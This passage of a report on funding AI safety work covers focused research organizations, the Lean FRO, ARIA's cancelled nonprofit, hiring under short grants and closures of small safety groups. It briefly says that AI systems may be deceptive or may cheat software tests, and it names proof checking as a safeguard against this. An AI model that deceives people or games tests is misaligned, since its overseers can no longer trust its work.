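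Both are companies with investors, so the difference lies in the terms each accepted. Apollo had also argued in two September posts that outside testing means little unless evaluators have the same access as employees. That was an awkward demand to make of potential customers, though Apollo also stood to gain from it because it can do embedded evaluations. A founder who takes investment and still wants the public to trust the results can ask for the same right to publish in every testing contract.

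## Focused research organizations and fixed-term block funding

Some safety projects would need twenty engineers for five years and have no customers when finished. The grants and investments described so far suit such projects badly. Project Tailwind's seed grants last three years at most, venture investors want something people will buy, and a university laboratory can't easily pay engineers industry wages. The focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit designed for this kind of project and built like a start-up, with one technical goal, a full-time team, a fixed budget and a planned end.

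The idea came from researchers who were mostly working on brain mapping in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, according to Winn's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*. Two of its originators, Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, published a policy memo on it in 2020. A year later Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up FROs. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues in Nature, proposed budgets of $20 million to $100 million over about five years. Convergent Research's *About FROs* now gives a narrower range of $20 million to $50 million for initial grants, with terms of three to seven years and teams of 10 to 30 people or more.

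An FRO with $35 million, 20 staff and five years could spend about $583,000 a month, or $350,000 per person per year, slightly more than Forethought does. Coefficient Giving would class that as scale funding. The five-year term matters more to the research than the higher spending. If hiring takes three months and the next application takes five, as in the earlier example, a five-year grant leaves 52 months for research, or 87 percent of the term, compared with a third for the one-year grant. Hiring 20 people takes longer than hiring two, so a real FRO would have somewhat less than 87 percent of its term left for research.

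### How Convergent chooses and supervises projects

Convergent Research has no grant budget for FROs. It interviews scientists and holds workshops to find tools or datasets that a whole field lacks, and it accepts short proposals from anyone. According to Convergent's *Get involved*, staff consult experts, then ask whether a donor in their network might be interested. If no donor is, even a good idea goes no further. If one is, staff help the founders write a long technical proposal with milestones and a plan for getting the results into use, and outside scientists review it.

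A donor who gives $10 million or more can anchor a new focused research organization. Others can join with $1 million or more, and can make their funding conditional on adequate progress. Convergent turns away projects that an existing laboratory or start-up could do, and has ruled out three or four because they might have been dangerous.

After launch, Convergent becomes the FRO's parent organization. It sits on the board, provides some administration, deals with funders, and can press for a change of strategy or leadership. Its view of milestones has changed. The first FROs copied DARPA and set precise numerical goals years ahead, which Marblestone and Gamick, in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, report was too rigid. They now advise a fixed long-term aim and a few go/no-go points, where a team tests the project's premise and may abandon the project. The team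 revises its short-term goals several times a year.

That is a large concession for a model whose selling point was predefined milestones. It also brings FROs closer to ARPA-E's way of working.

### The Lean FRO from first contact to planned end

Lean is a programming language that lets mathematicians write proofs a computer can check step by step. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013. By 2021 it had a large following, and Convergent suspected that better infrastructure for mathematics would help many other sciences. That autumn it approached de Moura and the other main developer, a graduate student named Sebastian Ullrich, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The Lean FRO opened in July 2023, nearly two years later, which is longer than founders without other jobs could have waited.

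The Lean FRO's known early funding was modest, with $5 million from Simons Foundation International and $1,967,868 from the Sloan Foundation (2023). The trader Alex Gerko gave another $5 million in July 2025, as Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko* reports. Slides by de Moura show that this pays for a team of five to work for three years on making Lean easier to use. Harmonic, an AI company whose model uses Lean to check its answers, added $300,000 in early 2026 (Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*). The Lean FRO says Amazon's donation in July 2026 was the largest in its history, so it must have been more than $5 million.

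Together these gifts exceed $17 million, and other donors have not published their amounts. The Lean FRO has therefore probably reached Convergent's $20 million minimum, but it did so by raising money during its term. In an interview for the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Rodriques calls five years of funding up front a good general guideline. Convergent tries to secure as much as possible at the start and finds it hard to raise more midway.

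The Lean FRO published a roadmap each year and reported its results against it. In September 2026 it switched to six-month roadmaps because its field was changing too fast for annual ones. The new roadmap leaves out a debugger, which users often ask for, because AI agents are already good at finding and fixing bugs. It includes work to make proofs easier to recheck with independently written checkers, and further hardening of Lean's own checker after a problem there.

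Lean has become central to AI mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem among the theorems that have been formalized, along with a result on how the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. In November 2026, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library expressed full confidence in the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, after computer checks (News Made Clear, *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof*, 2026). A proof checker like Lean matters for safety because it lets people rely on the work of an AI system they don't trust. Even if the system is unreliable or deceptive, a false proof should still fail the check.

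Lean's success isn't due to the FRO alone. Lean was ten years old when the FRO opened, volunteers had built much of its library, and AI companies had their own reasons to adopt it. De Moura says that users came to expect a better product as the community grew, and that "without this money, it would be impossible to run". His claim is plausible, because research grants reward papers more than maintenance, but we can't observe how Lean would have done without the money.

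The FRO must support itself by August 2028 and become the Lean Foundation, according to slides by de Moura. The Simons Foundation compares the plan to the foundations that look after the Linux operating system and the Rust programming language. With 20 months left, companies that depend on Lean look like the most likely source of income. Relying on their money is a drawback for a body that vouches for AI companies' proofs. Amazon, the FRO's largest donor, already employs de Moura, who leads the FRO and is its chief architect.

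### What other FROs have produced, and what follows them

Marblestone and Gamick report that the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, which develops methods for measuring proteins, has increased the number of samples a laboratory can analyse in parallel nearly 30-fold. Convergent Research announced that Forest Neurotech, which is building an ultrasound brain interface that doesn't penetrate the brain, received a $14 million commitment from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Other FROs have released a map of how drugs interact with their targets and a global atlas for measuring one method of using the ocean to remove carbon dioxide.

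Few FROs have reached the end of a term, since the first started only after Convergent's founding in 2021. In late 2025 Marblestone said that a small number had moved into new nonprofits and that the first major commercial spinouts were coming soon. Convergent asks every team to plan from the start for its work to continue in a permanent foundation, a government body or a company.

Cultivarium, which makes tools for studying unfamiliar microbes, found a fourth. In late 2025 it won a place in a British programme for "frontier research contractors", Watertown Bio reported. These organizations do research for government programmes and are modelled on the contractor that helped build the early internet. Cultivarium is staying in Massachusetts, so the main changes are who pays for its work and who chooses the problems.

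In all these cases, the planned end has worked more as a deadline for finding new funding than as a date for the team to finish and disband. The organization faces that deadline once in five years instead of once a year. There is no public list of what happened to every FRO, and the main accounts come from Convergent and its supporters, who have more reason to describe successful transitions than closures.

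### Institutes with no single goal

Block funding also covers several years, but the recipient chooses what to work on. An FRO that decides its problem is hopeless should stop, while an institute with block funding can move to another problem. This freedom makes it much harder for a funder to tell whether the money was well spent, because there is no promised tool to inspect.

Lean has received support through both a fixed-term FRO and a university centre. A few days before Convergent approached de Moura, Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre devoted to Lean, with no announced plan to close it. The FRO maintains the software, while a university centre can teach people to use it and pursue questions that arise later.

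The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a similar distinction in its "X-Labs" proposal, which has separate funding categories for open-ended institutes, teams that build a defined tool, and organizations like Convergent that create other organizations. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* gives the Arc Institute in California, which has supported teams of biomedical researchers since 2021, as an example of the open-ended kind.

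Some AI safety organizations already receive something close to block funding, though most of them have a track record. Epoch AI's $68 million in funding covers three years. FAR.AI, founded in 2022, raised $30 million from several funders for work that includes research, workshops and fellowships. Resolution's grant is the exception because it went to a new organization with a broad agenda.

A large funding commitment does not guarantee that an organization will last. Arena BioWorks, a biomedical institute, launched in January 2024 with $500 million and the broad aim of uncovering how diseases work. Its backers dissolved it less than two years later, and about 50 people lost their jobs, according to BioSpace's *Arena BioWorks Folds Less Than Two Years After Launch, Blames 'Policy Uncertainty'*. For anyone offered multi-year funding, the important term is the one that sets when the funder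 may stop paying.

### Safety problems that fit an FRO

Convergent's tests are a reasonable guide to which safety projects would suit the model. A project should aim to build something specific that needs a coordinated team and that neither a university nor a company is likely to build.

| Safety project | What the team would hand over | Who could take over | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that reveals tampering with AI chips | A tested design | Chip makers or a standards body | Good |
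| Software with proved security properties | Programs and proof tools | An open-source foundation | Good |
| Realistic cases of AI misbehaviour | A shared dataset | An evaluator that keeps it current | Good for a few years |
| Testing every new frontier model | A report on each model | Nobody, since the work never ends | Poor |
| A theory of why models deceive | Unknown in advance | Unknown | Poor |

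Hardware has the clearest case for an FRO. It needs engineers from several specialisms, it has few early customers, and a working prototype is easy to recognize. Verified software is similar, but a proof shows only that a program has a specified property, and nobody yet knows how to specify "does not deceive its users" for a large language model. An FRO could therefore protect the computers around an AI system long before it could certify the system itself.

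A dataset is easy to specify but goes out of date quickly. Examples collected from 2026 models may not apply well to 2029 models, and developers may train on anything the team publishes. Model testing suits an organization that expects to exist for as long as there are new models, so an FRO's planned end would be a weakness. An FRO could instead build the testing software and pass it to an evaluator such as METR.

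Theoretical research fits the focused research organization model worst. A team might want to know whether a model trained to behave well will keep its goals when it becomes more capable. It could set go/no-go points, but it couldn't say in its first year what it should show by its third, because the early results will determine what is worth proving. A funder would have to judge the quality of the team's thinking, which is what block funding is for. Convergent also warns applicants against directly attacking the biggest intellectual problem in a field, and in AI safety that problem is probably understanding alignment.

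FROs usually give away what they make, which is a problem for some safety work. A tool for finding flaws in AI safeguards also helps people who want to break them, so a safety FRO would need rules on what it releases before it hired anyone.

### A near miss in Britain

No AI safety organization appears to have launched as an FRO in 2025 or 2026. Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organizations* lists Convergent's ten American FROs by field, and the two under "artificial intelligence" both study the brain or mind. The Lean FRO is the most relevant to safety, but it wasn't set up for that purpose.

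The closest attempt came through ARIA, which paid Convergent to run a six-month residency for founders. Convergent reviewed nearly 100 applications and accepted five teams, one of which wanted to build "hardware for trustworthy AI". All five were due to pitch in London in December 2025. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) announced two launches. Meridial received £14 million for microscopes that track connections in living brains, and Echo Labs received £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. The hardware team was not one of the two, though it may have found money elsewhere.

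### ARIA's plan for one safety organization

The £18 million AI safety nonprofit that ARIA planned, then cancelled in November 2025, would have resembled an FRO in having a fixed budget, technical milestones and a defined task, which was to adapt frontier AI to produce systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The award would have taken nearly a third of the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. But it would have lasted only two years, and ARIA wanted the organization to find long-term funding and continue afterwards.

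ARIA excluded companies and barred universities from hosting the work directly, because it doubted that either could meet its standards for governance and security. The winner would have needed strong protection against theft and a board whose sole mission was to make sure the technology served humanity.

After the cancellation, ARIA focused on the mathematical toolkit that the new organization would have used, and widened its scope from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple suggested that the first demonstration be a firewall with proven security properties, protecting connections in power grids and water systems. ARIA will open-source the toolkit, partly so that frontier laboratories can train models on it. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests, because the proof must cover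 every case.

The technical part of Dalrymple's forecast has held up well. By September 2026 Anthropic had announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had helped improve a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, with a proof also written in Lean. A new nonprofit with £18 million would have struggled to match the models behind those results.

The cancellation still left ARIA needing another long-term home for the toolkit's code, which the nonprofit would have taken over maintaining in autumn 2027 under the original timetable. ARIA had also wanted a secure, independent institution to host the work, and better models from the frontier laboratories do not provide one.

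### Objections to large fixed-term bets

Funding an FRO means committing tens of millions of dollars to people who may never have run an organization. Marblestone and Gamick admit that some founders struggle to make quick decisions, release imperfect work or manage a growing staff, and they now recommend executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. Rodriques describes the model as "still an experiment". Its results so far are encouraging, but there is no comparison group, and Convergent chose which results to highlight.

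The best way to limit the risk of a large grant is to fund a small test first. Donors can pay prospective founders to work full-time on the riskiest part of a plan, and Convergent wants more ways to start projects with just enough money to test whether a full FRO is practical. The British residency similarly took five teams and launched two. In AI safety, a Tailwind pre-seed grant could serve the same purpose. If each test cost $1 million and one in ten stopped a bad $35 million project, ten tests would cost $10 million and save $35 million.

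Lock-in is the more serious objection in a field that changes as fast as AI. A five-year plan written in 2021 would have assumed models that could barely write a short proof. Rodriques replies that the term should depend on the mission, so three years is fine if that is all the work needs. Frequent replanning also helps, as it did at the Lean FRO. But replanning could not have saved ARIA's organization if someone else was about to offer its central product.

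The Lean FRO makes a checker, which becomes more useful as AI mathematics improves and gives people more proofs to check. ARIA's nonprofit would have built the AI itself, which the frontier laboratories were already improving with far more money. A safety founder who wants five years of funding should therefore be able to explain why better AI will make the product more useful. Tamper-evident hardware and secure testing facilities probably meet this test, but a specialized model for finding software flaws probably doesn't.

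Critics also expect staff to leave as the end approaches. Convergent answers that people from a successful FRO will be leading experts in the field it created and will have plenty of offers. That may be true, but those offers could also lead them to leave in year four. Nobody has published turnover figures. The objection is stronger if the alternative is a permanent post than if it is a job at another new safety group, where staff may face an end date every year. An FRO can also pay people to stay. A bonus of three months' salary for 20 people earning $200,000 each would cost $1 million, about 3 percent of a $35 million budget.

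Money is the tightest constraint. Convergent has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 donors since 2021, but Marblestone and Gamick estimate that 100 to 200 problems are suited to FROs, which would cost $2 billion to $10 billion in total at $20 million to $50 million each. In AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round would have paid for one FRO of ordinary size. Coefficient Giving could afford several, so a safety FRO would depend on one funder as much as Resolution does.

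The US government could change this. The National Science Foundation's $1.5 billion X-Labs programme follows the FRO model closely, according to *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding*. Over ten years, that would pay for 30 to 75 organizations of the size Convergent launches, but safety teams would have to compete with every other field of science. Marblestone, Convergent's main advocate, was due to move from chief executive to an advisory role on December 1, 2026, according to Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology*.

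## How short funding affects hiring and founders' time

A founder who wins a one-year grant and spends three months hiring can offer an engineer nine months of work, while a focused research organization can offer several years. The founder expects to renew the grant, but the engineer has to judge how likely that is.

### What a short guarantee costs a candidate

Suppose a job pays $130,000, and a candidate thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the funder won't renew the grant. If that happens, the candidate expects to spend four months looking for work without pay. The expected loss is 0.3 × 4 × $10,833, or $13,000, a tenth of a year's salary. The founder can offset this with higher pay or promise four months' severance. Severance has the same expected cost, but the founder has to keep $43,333 per person in reserve. For two colleagues, that is about 15 percent of the $564,000 that the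 three-person team in the earlier examples has to spend.

A tenth of a salary is small compared with the gap between nonprofit and AI lab pay. Someone who chooses a new nonprofit over Anthropic gives up far more in shares than in job security. Security probably matters most to people with dependants or few other offers, and many of them never apply, so founders don't notice losing these candidates.

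Short funding's effect on hiring is hard to measure, because no safety organization seems to have published how many candidates turned it down for that reason. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argued in 2023 that many people prefer the regular environment of an organization, even a fairly new one, to the uncertainty of independent research. That claim is based on experience of the field, not a count of candidates. If it is right, a group with a year's funding may look safe to a researcher living on personal grants but risky to an engineer with a permanent job.

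Some people will accept short-term jobs. Anthropic's residencies last at most six months, and the company presumably expects to fill them, though it pays several times what a new nonprofit can.

### Contracts, notice periods and visas

Founders who can't promise more than a year of work sometimes offer fixed-term contracts. This changes less than it seems to in the United States, where most employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. A permanent job at a nonprofit with nine months of cash is hardly safer than a nine-month contract. In Britain, employees qualify for statutory redundancy pay only after two years, so a new group there also saves little by using short contracts.

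Timaeus's advertisement for contractors gives a rough idea of what such terms cost. Timaeus offered a premium of about 30 percent, but contractors usually pay for their own benefits and the employer's share of payroll tax. Those cost about 25 percent of salary in the earlier example, so only a small part of the premium was left to compensate for job insecurity.

Senior staff in Britain commonly have to give three months' notice. If the example team's founder takes three months to choose two colleagues and both then work out their notice, they start in month seven. If renewing the grant takes five months, the founder has to apply at the end of that month.

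The team has meanwhile paid only one salary for half a year. If the grant ends after month 12, the team will have spent about $401,500 and will return the remaining $162,500 to the funder. With an extension, the money would last 15.5 months and the new colleagues would have about four and a half months to produce results before the application. Founders who plan to recruit people from settled jobs should therefore ask at the start for a later end date, which costs the funder nothing extra.

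Visas add another delay. American employers subject to the annual limit on H-1B visas, the main type for skilled staff, enter a lottery in March for jobs that start in October. Some research nonprofits are exempt from the limit. A founder whose nine-month grant began on March 1 would have two months of funding left when the new hire arrived. H-1B workers who lose their jobs normally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, so they may have to leave the country if the grant isn't renewed. Because of these rules, short grants almost certainly affect foreign candidates, but nobody seems to have counted how many safety groups have lost a hire this way.

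### Do senior people refuse first?

People with secure senior jobs have the most to lose by moving. A tenured professor who resigns may never get tenure again, and a laboratory researcher forfeits unvested shares. But a well-known researcher can usually find another job quickly, so the prospect of months without pay worries them less than it would a junior researcher.

Short funding doesn't always prevent a new organization from hiring experienced staff. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for mandatory safety rules from 2023 to 2025, was under two years old and never had secure funding. It still hired three government relations staff who each had at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill, and a communications director with more than 30 years in the field. They accepted less than the market rate because they believed in the mission, according to Jason Green-Lowe,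 the center's executive director.

In 2024 the center tried offering still lower salaries, and Green-Lowe reports that the candidates who applied "tended to have serious and obvious problems". This is one employer's impression of a few hiring rounds, and it concerns pay, not the length of the guarantee. But it is a rare firsthand account from a small safety group of what happened when it offered worse terms.

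The effect on retention was more visible. When the center had about a month of money left, Green-Lowe encouraged staff to look for other jobs, and expected to have to replace some of them even if donors rescued it. An organization saved by a late renewal can therefore still lose staff, whom the founder then has to replace.

### Hours spent on money and hours spent on hiring

Green-Lowe also reports that in 2024 it took about 80 hours of a founder's time to find and recruit a new member of staff, and about one hour to raise the money for that person's annual pay. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. At 80 hours each, ten hires take 20 working weeks. A founder who loses a colleague to a funding scare spends another 80 hours on recruitment, and the replacement then needs months to learn the job.

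The one-hour figure came from an exceptionally good year. Applying to four funders at 20 hours each, about what Coefficient Giving's first investigations usually take, uses 80 hours, or about 12 percent of a founder's working time in a four-month research window. That is a real loss for a single founder who is also the team's best researcher, but it is no more time than it takes to recruit one person.

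Filling in forms is only part of fundraising. After its 2025 appeal, Apart Research said that nonprofits spend an "immense amount of time" on campaigns, though it didn't say how many hours. Its advice to others was mostly about work outside the application. It wished it had spent more time in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered funders' doubts before they decided, and it had underestimated how much personal stories from participants would help.

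Apart estimated that better publicity has a lead time of about six months and that donors from outside AI safety usually take two years to bring in. A pre-seed grant from Project Tailwind lasts 18 months at most, so even a founder who starts courting new donors on the first day will probably have to return to the same few AI safety funders for the second grant.

Established groups have a different reason to spread their fundraising. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. Each dollar from elsewhere can then bring in roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. To get the same protection, a new team would have to raise at least half its budget from smaller funders, each with its own application form and schedule. For the example team, that is $282,000 a year, more than the median award in the Survival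 and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

Larger charities hire fundraisers to write grant applications. Until the Center for AI Policy got a director of development in October 2024, Green-Lowe wrote all its applications while drafting model legislation, managing the team and recruiting. A group of three can't afford a fundraiser, and this is one of the clearer ways a small first grant takes time from research.

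### Apart Research's appeal in 2025

Apart Research runs weekend research events and mentors the best participants through to published papers. By mid-2025 it was two and a half years old and had 22 peer-reviewed publications. Its funding ran out in June. In an appeal on Manifund, Apart asked for its full annual budget of $954,800, for a staff of eight, and gave donors 21 days. Early in the campaign, the page had raised $346.

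The appeal described what Apart could do with smaller sums. With $238,700, the research and events could continue for three months, and $477,400 would cover the rest of the year. With $120,000, Apart could survive in some form and keep developing its automated tools, but it would have to cut staff and stop all its programmes.

The immediate cause was a rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund, which Apart had confidently expected to renew its support. Apart says the fund's grantmaker had rated its application second highest of those they handled, but the fund was short of money and the request was too large. Other funders answered late. Apart could get money for specific research projects fairly easily, but support for the organization as a whole came mostly from three funders, so one refusal left it with few alternatives.

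Apart also blamed its own forecast. Its funding had grown from 2022 to 2024, and it had expanded on the assumption that this would continue. Its new budget was 40 percent higher than the total of about $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12 months. In hindsight, it thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer.

In November 2025 Apart Research reported about four full-time staff, half the number in its summer budget. It had organized five events since June, including one that month with more than 1,000 participants, the largest AI safety hackathon up to then. But it was at capacity and could not support all the qualified applicants to its mentoring programmes without more money. It expected the posts it wanted to fill in 2026 to cost about $80,000 for communications, $90,000 for a project manager and $100,000 for an engineer.

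Around the time of the fundraiser, Apart Research's co-founder Esben Kran became chair of the board and interim chief executive, according to the organization. His main task was to find a successor, and he was also building the for-profit Seldon. Kran may have changed roles even without the funding shortage, but whoever took over had to learn the job with half the staff and little money in reserve.

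### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The center's money ran out faster. In May 2025 it had ten staff and about $150,000 in cash, and it was spending at least $133,000 a month, so it had just over a month of runway. Eight funders had already said no or not replied. Five possible sources remained, but one expected to announce its grants in June, another would probably pay in September or October, and a third could pay only towards the end of the year.

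Green-Lowe saw no useful way to cut costs. Salaries and health insurance took more than 90 percent of the budget, and the Center for AI Policy had only two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. It later announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was closing after two years for lack of funding, though new donations might still revive it.

The center closed because its income collapsed, but its earlier hiring had left it no room to absorb the loss. It had reached ten staff only in January, after averaging about six. With six, it would have spent roughly $80,000 a month and saved about $213,000 over four months. Together with its existing cash, that would have lasted until mid-September, close to the date of the autumn grant. Green-Lowe would object that the center had tried working without some of these posts and lost credibility in Congress.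 Others in the field put more of the blame on the center, which they think hired too quickly and gave people roles that didn't suit them.

Both appeals come from organizations that were asking for money at the time. Green-Lowe says the funders gave no specific criticism and said only that other opportunities looked better, that politics no longer seemed effective or that third parties had doubts. These answers don't show whether the center was unlucky or the funders judged it correctly.

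Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning researchers to safety work, closed in the same year. Over 12 months it had applied to every major funder of such work and heard little or nothing about why they refused. An earlier appeal had asked for $200,000, which, with its remaining funds, would have paid for a year. That is less than the median Survival and Flourishing Fund award, so a general shortage of money doesn't explain the refusals well. Funders either doubted the project or never examined it closely. Arkose had one-to-one calls with 311 professionals, and 78 percent of those who gave feedback said the call sped up their move into safety. Only about half responded, so a sceptical funder had some reason to discount the figure.

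### The scarcity-mindset argument

Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that underfunded organizations can also develop a "scarcity mindset" and fail to act when they could have had a large effect. Vael Gates wrote the post in November with an anonymous co-author, after working full-time in grassroots advocacy and founding Humans in Control. The post is mainly a survey of organizations that mobilize the public. Gates thinks these organizations have received far less money than other parts of the field, and that more would help within weeks.

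The argument is plausible, since a founder with three months of cash has good reason to refuse a lease, a senior hire or a campaign that pays off in a year. But most of the summaries in the post come from the organizations themselves, and nobody has independently checked their claims. The point about mindset is Gates's own commentary, which the post describes as often lightly held. Testing that point would require comparing similar groups with more and less money, and thinking small may itself lead groups to raise less.

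The two closures don't fit well with the argument that short funding leads organizations to give up larger plans. With a month of cash left, Green-Lowe was still planning to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn. The center spent its last normal week finishing an estimate of what its model legislation would cost. Arkose chose to close rather than reshape its work to please funders. These groups lost the staff and time to carry out their plans, but were apparently still willing to make them. However, organizations that had given up their larger plans would be unlikely to say so in a public appeal.

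Gates also points out that turning money into results takes time, so a short grant would do little to relieve a scarcity mindset. A founder with six months of new money soon starts planning for when it runs out.

### What a short first grant is good for

Founding teams often change in their first year, and a short grant makes those changes easier to handle. The Center for AI Policy's 2023 launch announcement named Thomas Larsen as chief executive and Green-Lowe as legislative director. The four original members were volunteers with no political experience. Much of that team left soon after the first professional hires, and Green-Lowe ended up running the group. If a funder had committed three years of salaries to the original plan, it would have had to renegotiate almost all of the grant's terms.

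A founder who works alone or with one partner for nine months can find out whether the idea holds up and whether the two work well together. If not, they can stop without laying anyone off. This is a good reason to make the exploratory grant short, and a short grant does little harm as long as the founders hire no employees during it. Problems arise when founders use exploratory money to recruit people who think they are joining an established organization.

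Some groups have started small and grown well. Kairos, founded in mid-2024 to help talented people enter the field, later raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, evidently because of its early work. It doubled its staff in six months, planned to double again in the next six and had ten posts open. Because this hiring came with two years of funding, Kairos is better evidence for funding proven teams generously than for keeping them on short grants.

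### Money, founders or grantmakers

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy could raise money faster than it could hire, but a year later it didn't have enough money to pay its staff. So the main limit on hiring can change within months from a lack of candidates to a lack of money. It can also differ between organizations at the same time.

In late 2025 Coefficient Giving said that it and other funders received no promising applications for most of the projects they wanted to see, such as tools for monitoring deployed AI for dangerous behaviour. It responded by choosing a project, searching for a founder and persuading that person to take the money, which takes much more staff time than judging applications. By May 2026 it expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. It had closed one call for proposals to free staff to search for founders, and had extended its own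 hiring deadline because too few people applied.

Both statements appeared in job advertisements, where employers have good reason to stress a shortage of staff. Kairos and Constellation say that one of the field's largest gaps is in generalists, such as programme managers, operations staff and founders, because ambitious juniors follow clearer paths into research. They were announcing a residency to train generalists, so they also had an interest in stressing the shortage. But a hiring manager at a well-funded group would probably recognize the problem.

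A commenter who has sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund disputed Coefficient's account, naming five established organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that the commenter said could each make good use of another $10 million. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that such groups may want other funders, may have received a grant recently, or may have good uses for the money that still fall below Coefficient's standard. Forethought gave a more direct example in its appeal for 2026, saying that a lack of money might leave it with fewer researchers than it thought best.

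An established research group can be short of both money and people, and the size of its next grant decides how many good candidates it turns away. An unknown founder is limited instead by grantmakers' time and confidence. Arkose needed a fairly small sum, but no grantmaker was convinced by its case or had time to examine it, so more money alone would not have helped. If Gates is right, grassroots and advocacy groups still appear to be short of money, and they can't assume that the growth in research funding will reach them.

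## How short funding affects the choice of research

Suppose the three-person team from the earlier examples has a one-year grant and will have four months of research to show when it applies for renewal. It could run a known test for deception on several new models and have a paper in three months. Or it could try to work out why training produces deceptive models, which might take three years and might fail. Critics of short grants expect the team to choose the test even if it thinks the second project matters more.

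One argument is that founders choose research that will show results sooner because they know that funders renew teams with visible results, and that slow research won't have any by the time the team has to apply for renewal.

Nobody seems to have published data on how AI safety groups choose their projects, let alone on how grant length affects the choice. The best evidence comes from academic science and laboratory experiments, and most of it concerns people whose jobs were more secure than a founder's.

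### What funders reward at renewal

The first step looks roughly right for AI safety, since Coefficient Giving pays more attention to what the founders have done since the last grant when it considers a renewal. Results don't guarantee a renewal, though. Apart Research had 22 peer-reviewed publications when the Long-Term Future Fund turned it down.

A funder can also choose to overlook an early lack of results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports leading biologists for several years at a time and urges them to take risks. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied the reappointments of 71 of its investigators to see whether it follows through on this. Those who had published more were no more likely to be reappointed after the first term, though the institute still let about 15 percent of investigators go at that point. After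 the second term, each extra paper raised the chance of reappointment by about two percentage points, and each extra paper among the most-cited 1 percent raised it by about five.

### How long slow research takes to show

For the first three years after their appointment, HHMI investigators published about as many highly cited papers as similar scientists who relied on federal grants. They published more only after four or five years. Project Tailwind's seed grants last three years at most, so a team that followed the same pattern would see no increase in highly cited papers before its grant ended.

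Azoulay and colleagues open with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work, and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded the application anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked, and NIH renewed the grant. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. He later wrote that without good data in time, his funding would have stopped abruptly.

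Capecchi's story supports the argument for longer grants, because an 18-month grant would have run out long before he had his evidence. But it also shows that a determined researcher may take the risk despite a deadline and hostile reviewers.

Most AI research moves faster than biology because experiments don't have to wait for animals to breed. A team can train a small model and test it within days. Theory is slower, but it can produce signs of progress, such as a proof for a simplified case or a clear account of why an approach failed. Only a reader who knows the subject can judge their value, so whether a slow project counts as having results by month four depends partly on who reads the application.

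### Why early failure is so expensive

Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) studies how to pay someone who can either repeat what already works or try something new. For example, suppose a known method gives a team a good result in half of all years, and a new method has a 30 percent chance of being better. If the new method is better, it gives a good result in 90 percent of years. If it isn't, it gives one in only 10 percent.

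In its first year the new method produces a result with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so it looks worse than the known one. But a team that gets a first-year result can keep the new method and expect to succeed in about 74 percent of later years, and a team that gets nothing can go back to the known method. The table gives the expected number of good results under different funding terms.

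| Funding | Known method | New method tried first |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Three years guaranteed | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Five years guaranteed | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| One year, then four more only after a result | 1.50 | 1.34 |

With these numbers, the new method is worth trying only if the team has more than three guaranteed years of funding. In the last row, funding can also last up to five years, but the new method is the worse choice because a failed first year ends the organization before it can go back to what works.

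Manso concludes that the best way to encourage new approaches is to tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for long-term success. Job security and quick feedback also help. The funder has to commit to this in advance, which is hard because stopping will often look sensible after a bad first year. The earlier calculation in favour of paying in stages assumed a fixed project, but a team that knows a checkpoint is coming may pick a project that is sure to pass it. The funder then loses part of what it gains by being able to stop.

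### A lemonade stand with a threat of closure

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this idea by having people run a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Each player got a letter from the previous manager, who had done fairly well in the business district and had never tried selling anywhere else. Players could fine-tune the old recipe or move the stand and experiment with new ones. The school was the best location, but players who moved there had to change several other things, such as the price and the sugar, before profits caught up.

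Players were on one of five contracts, chosen at random, with 46 to 78 people on each.

| Contract | Share of players who ended at the school |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten rounds if profits are low | 45% |
| The same threat, with a small payment if the game ends early | 65% |

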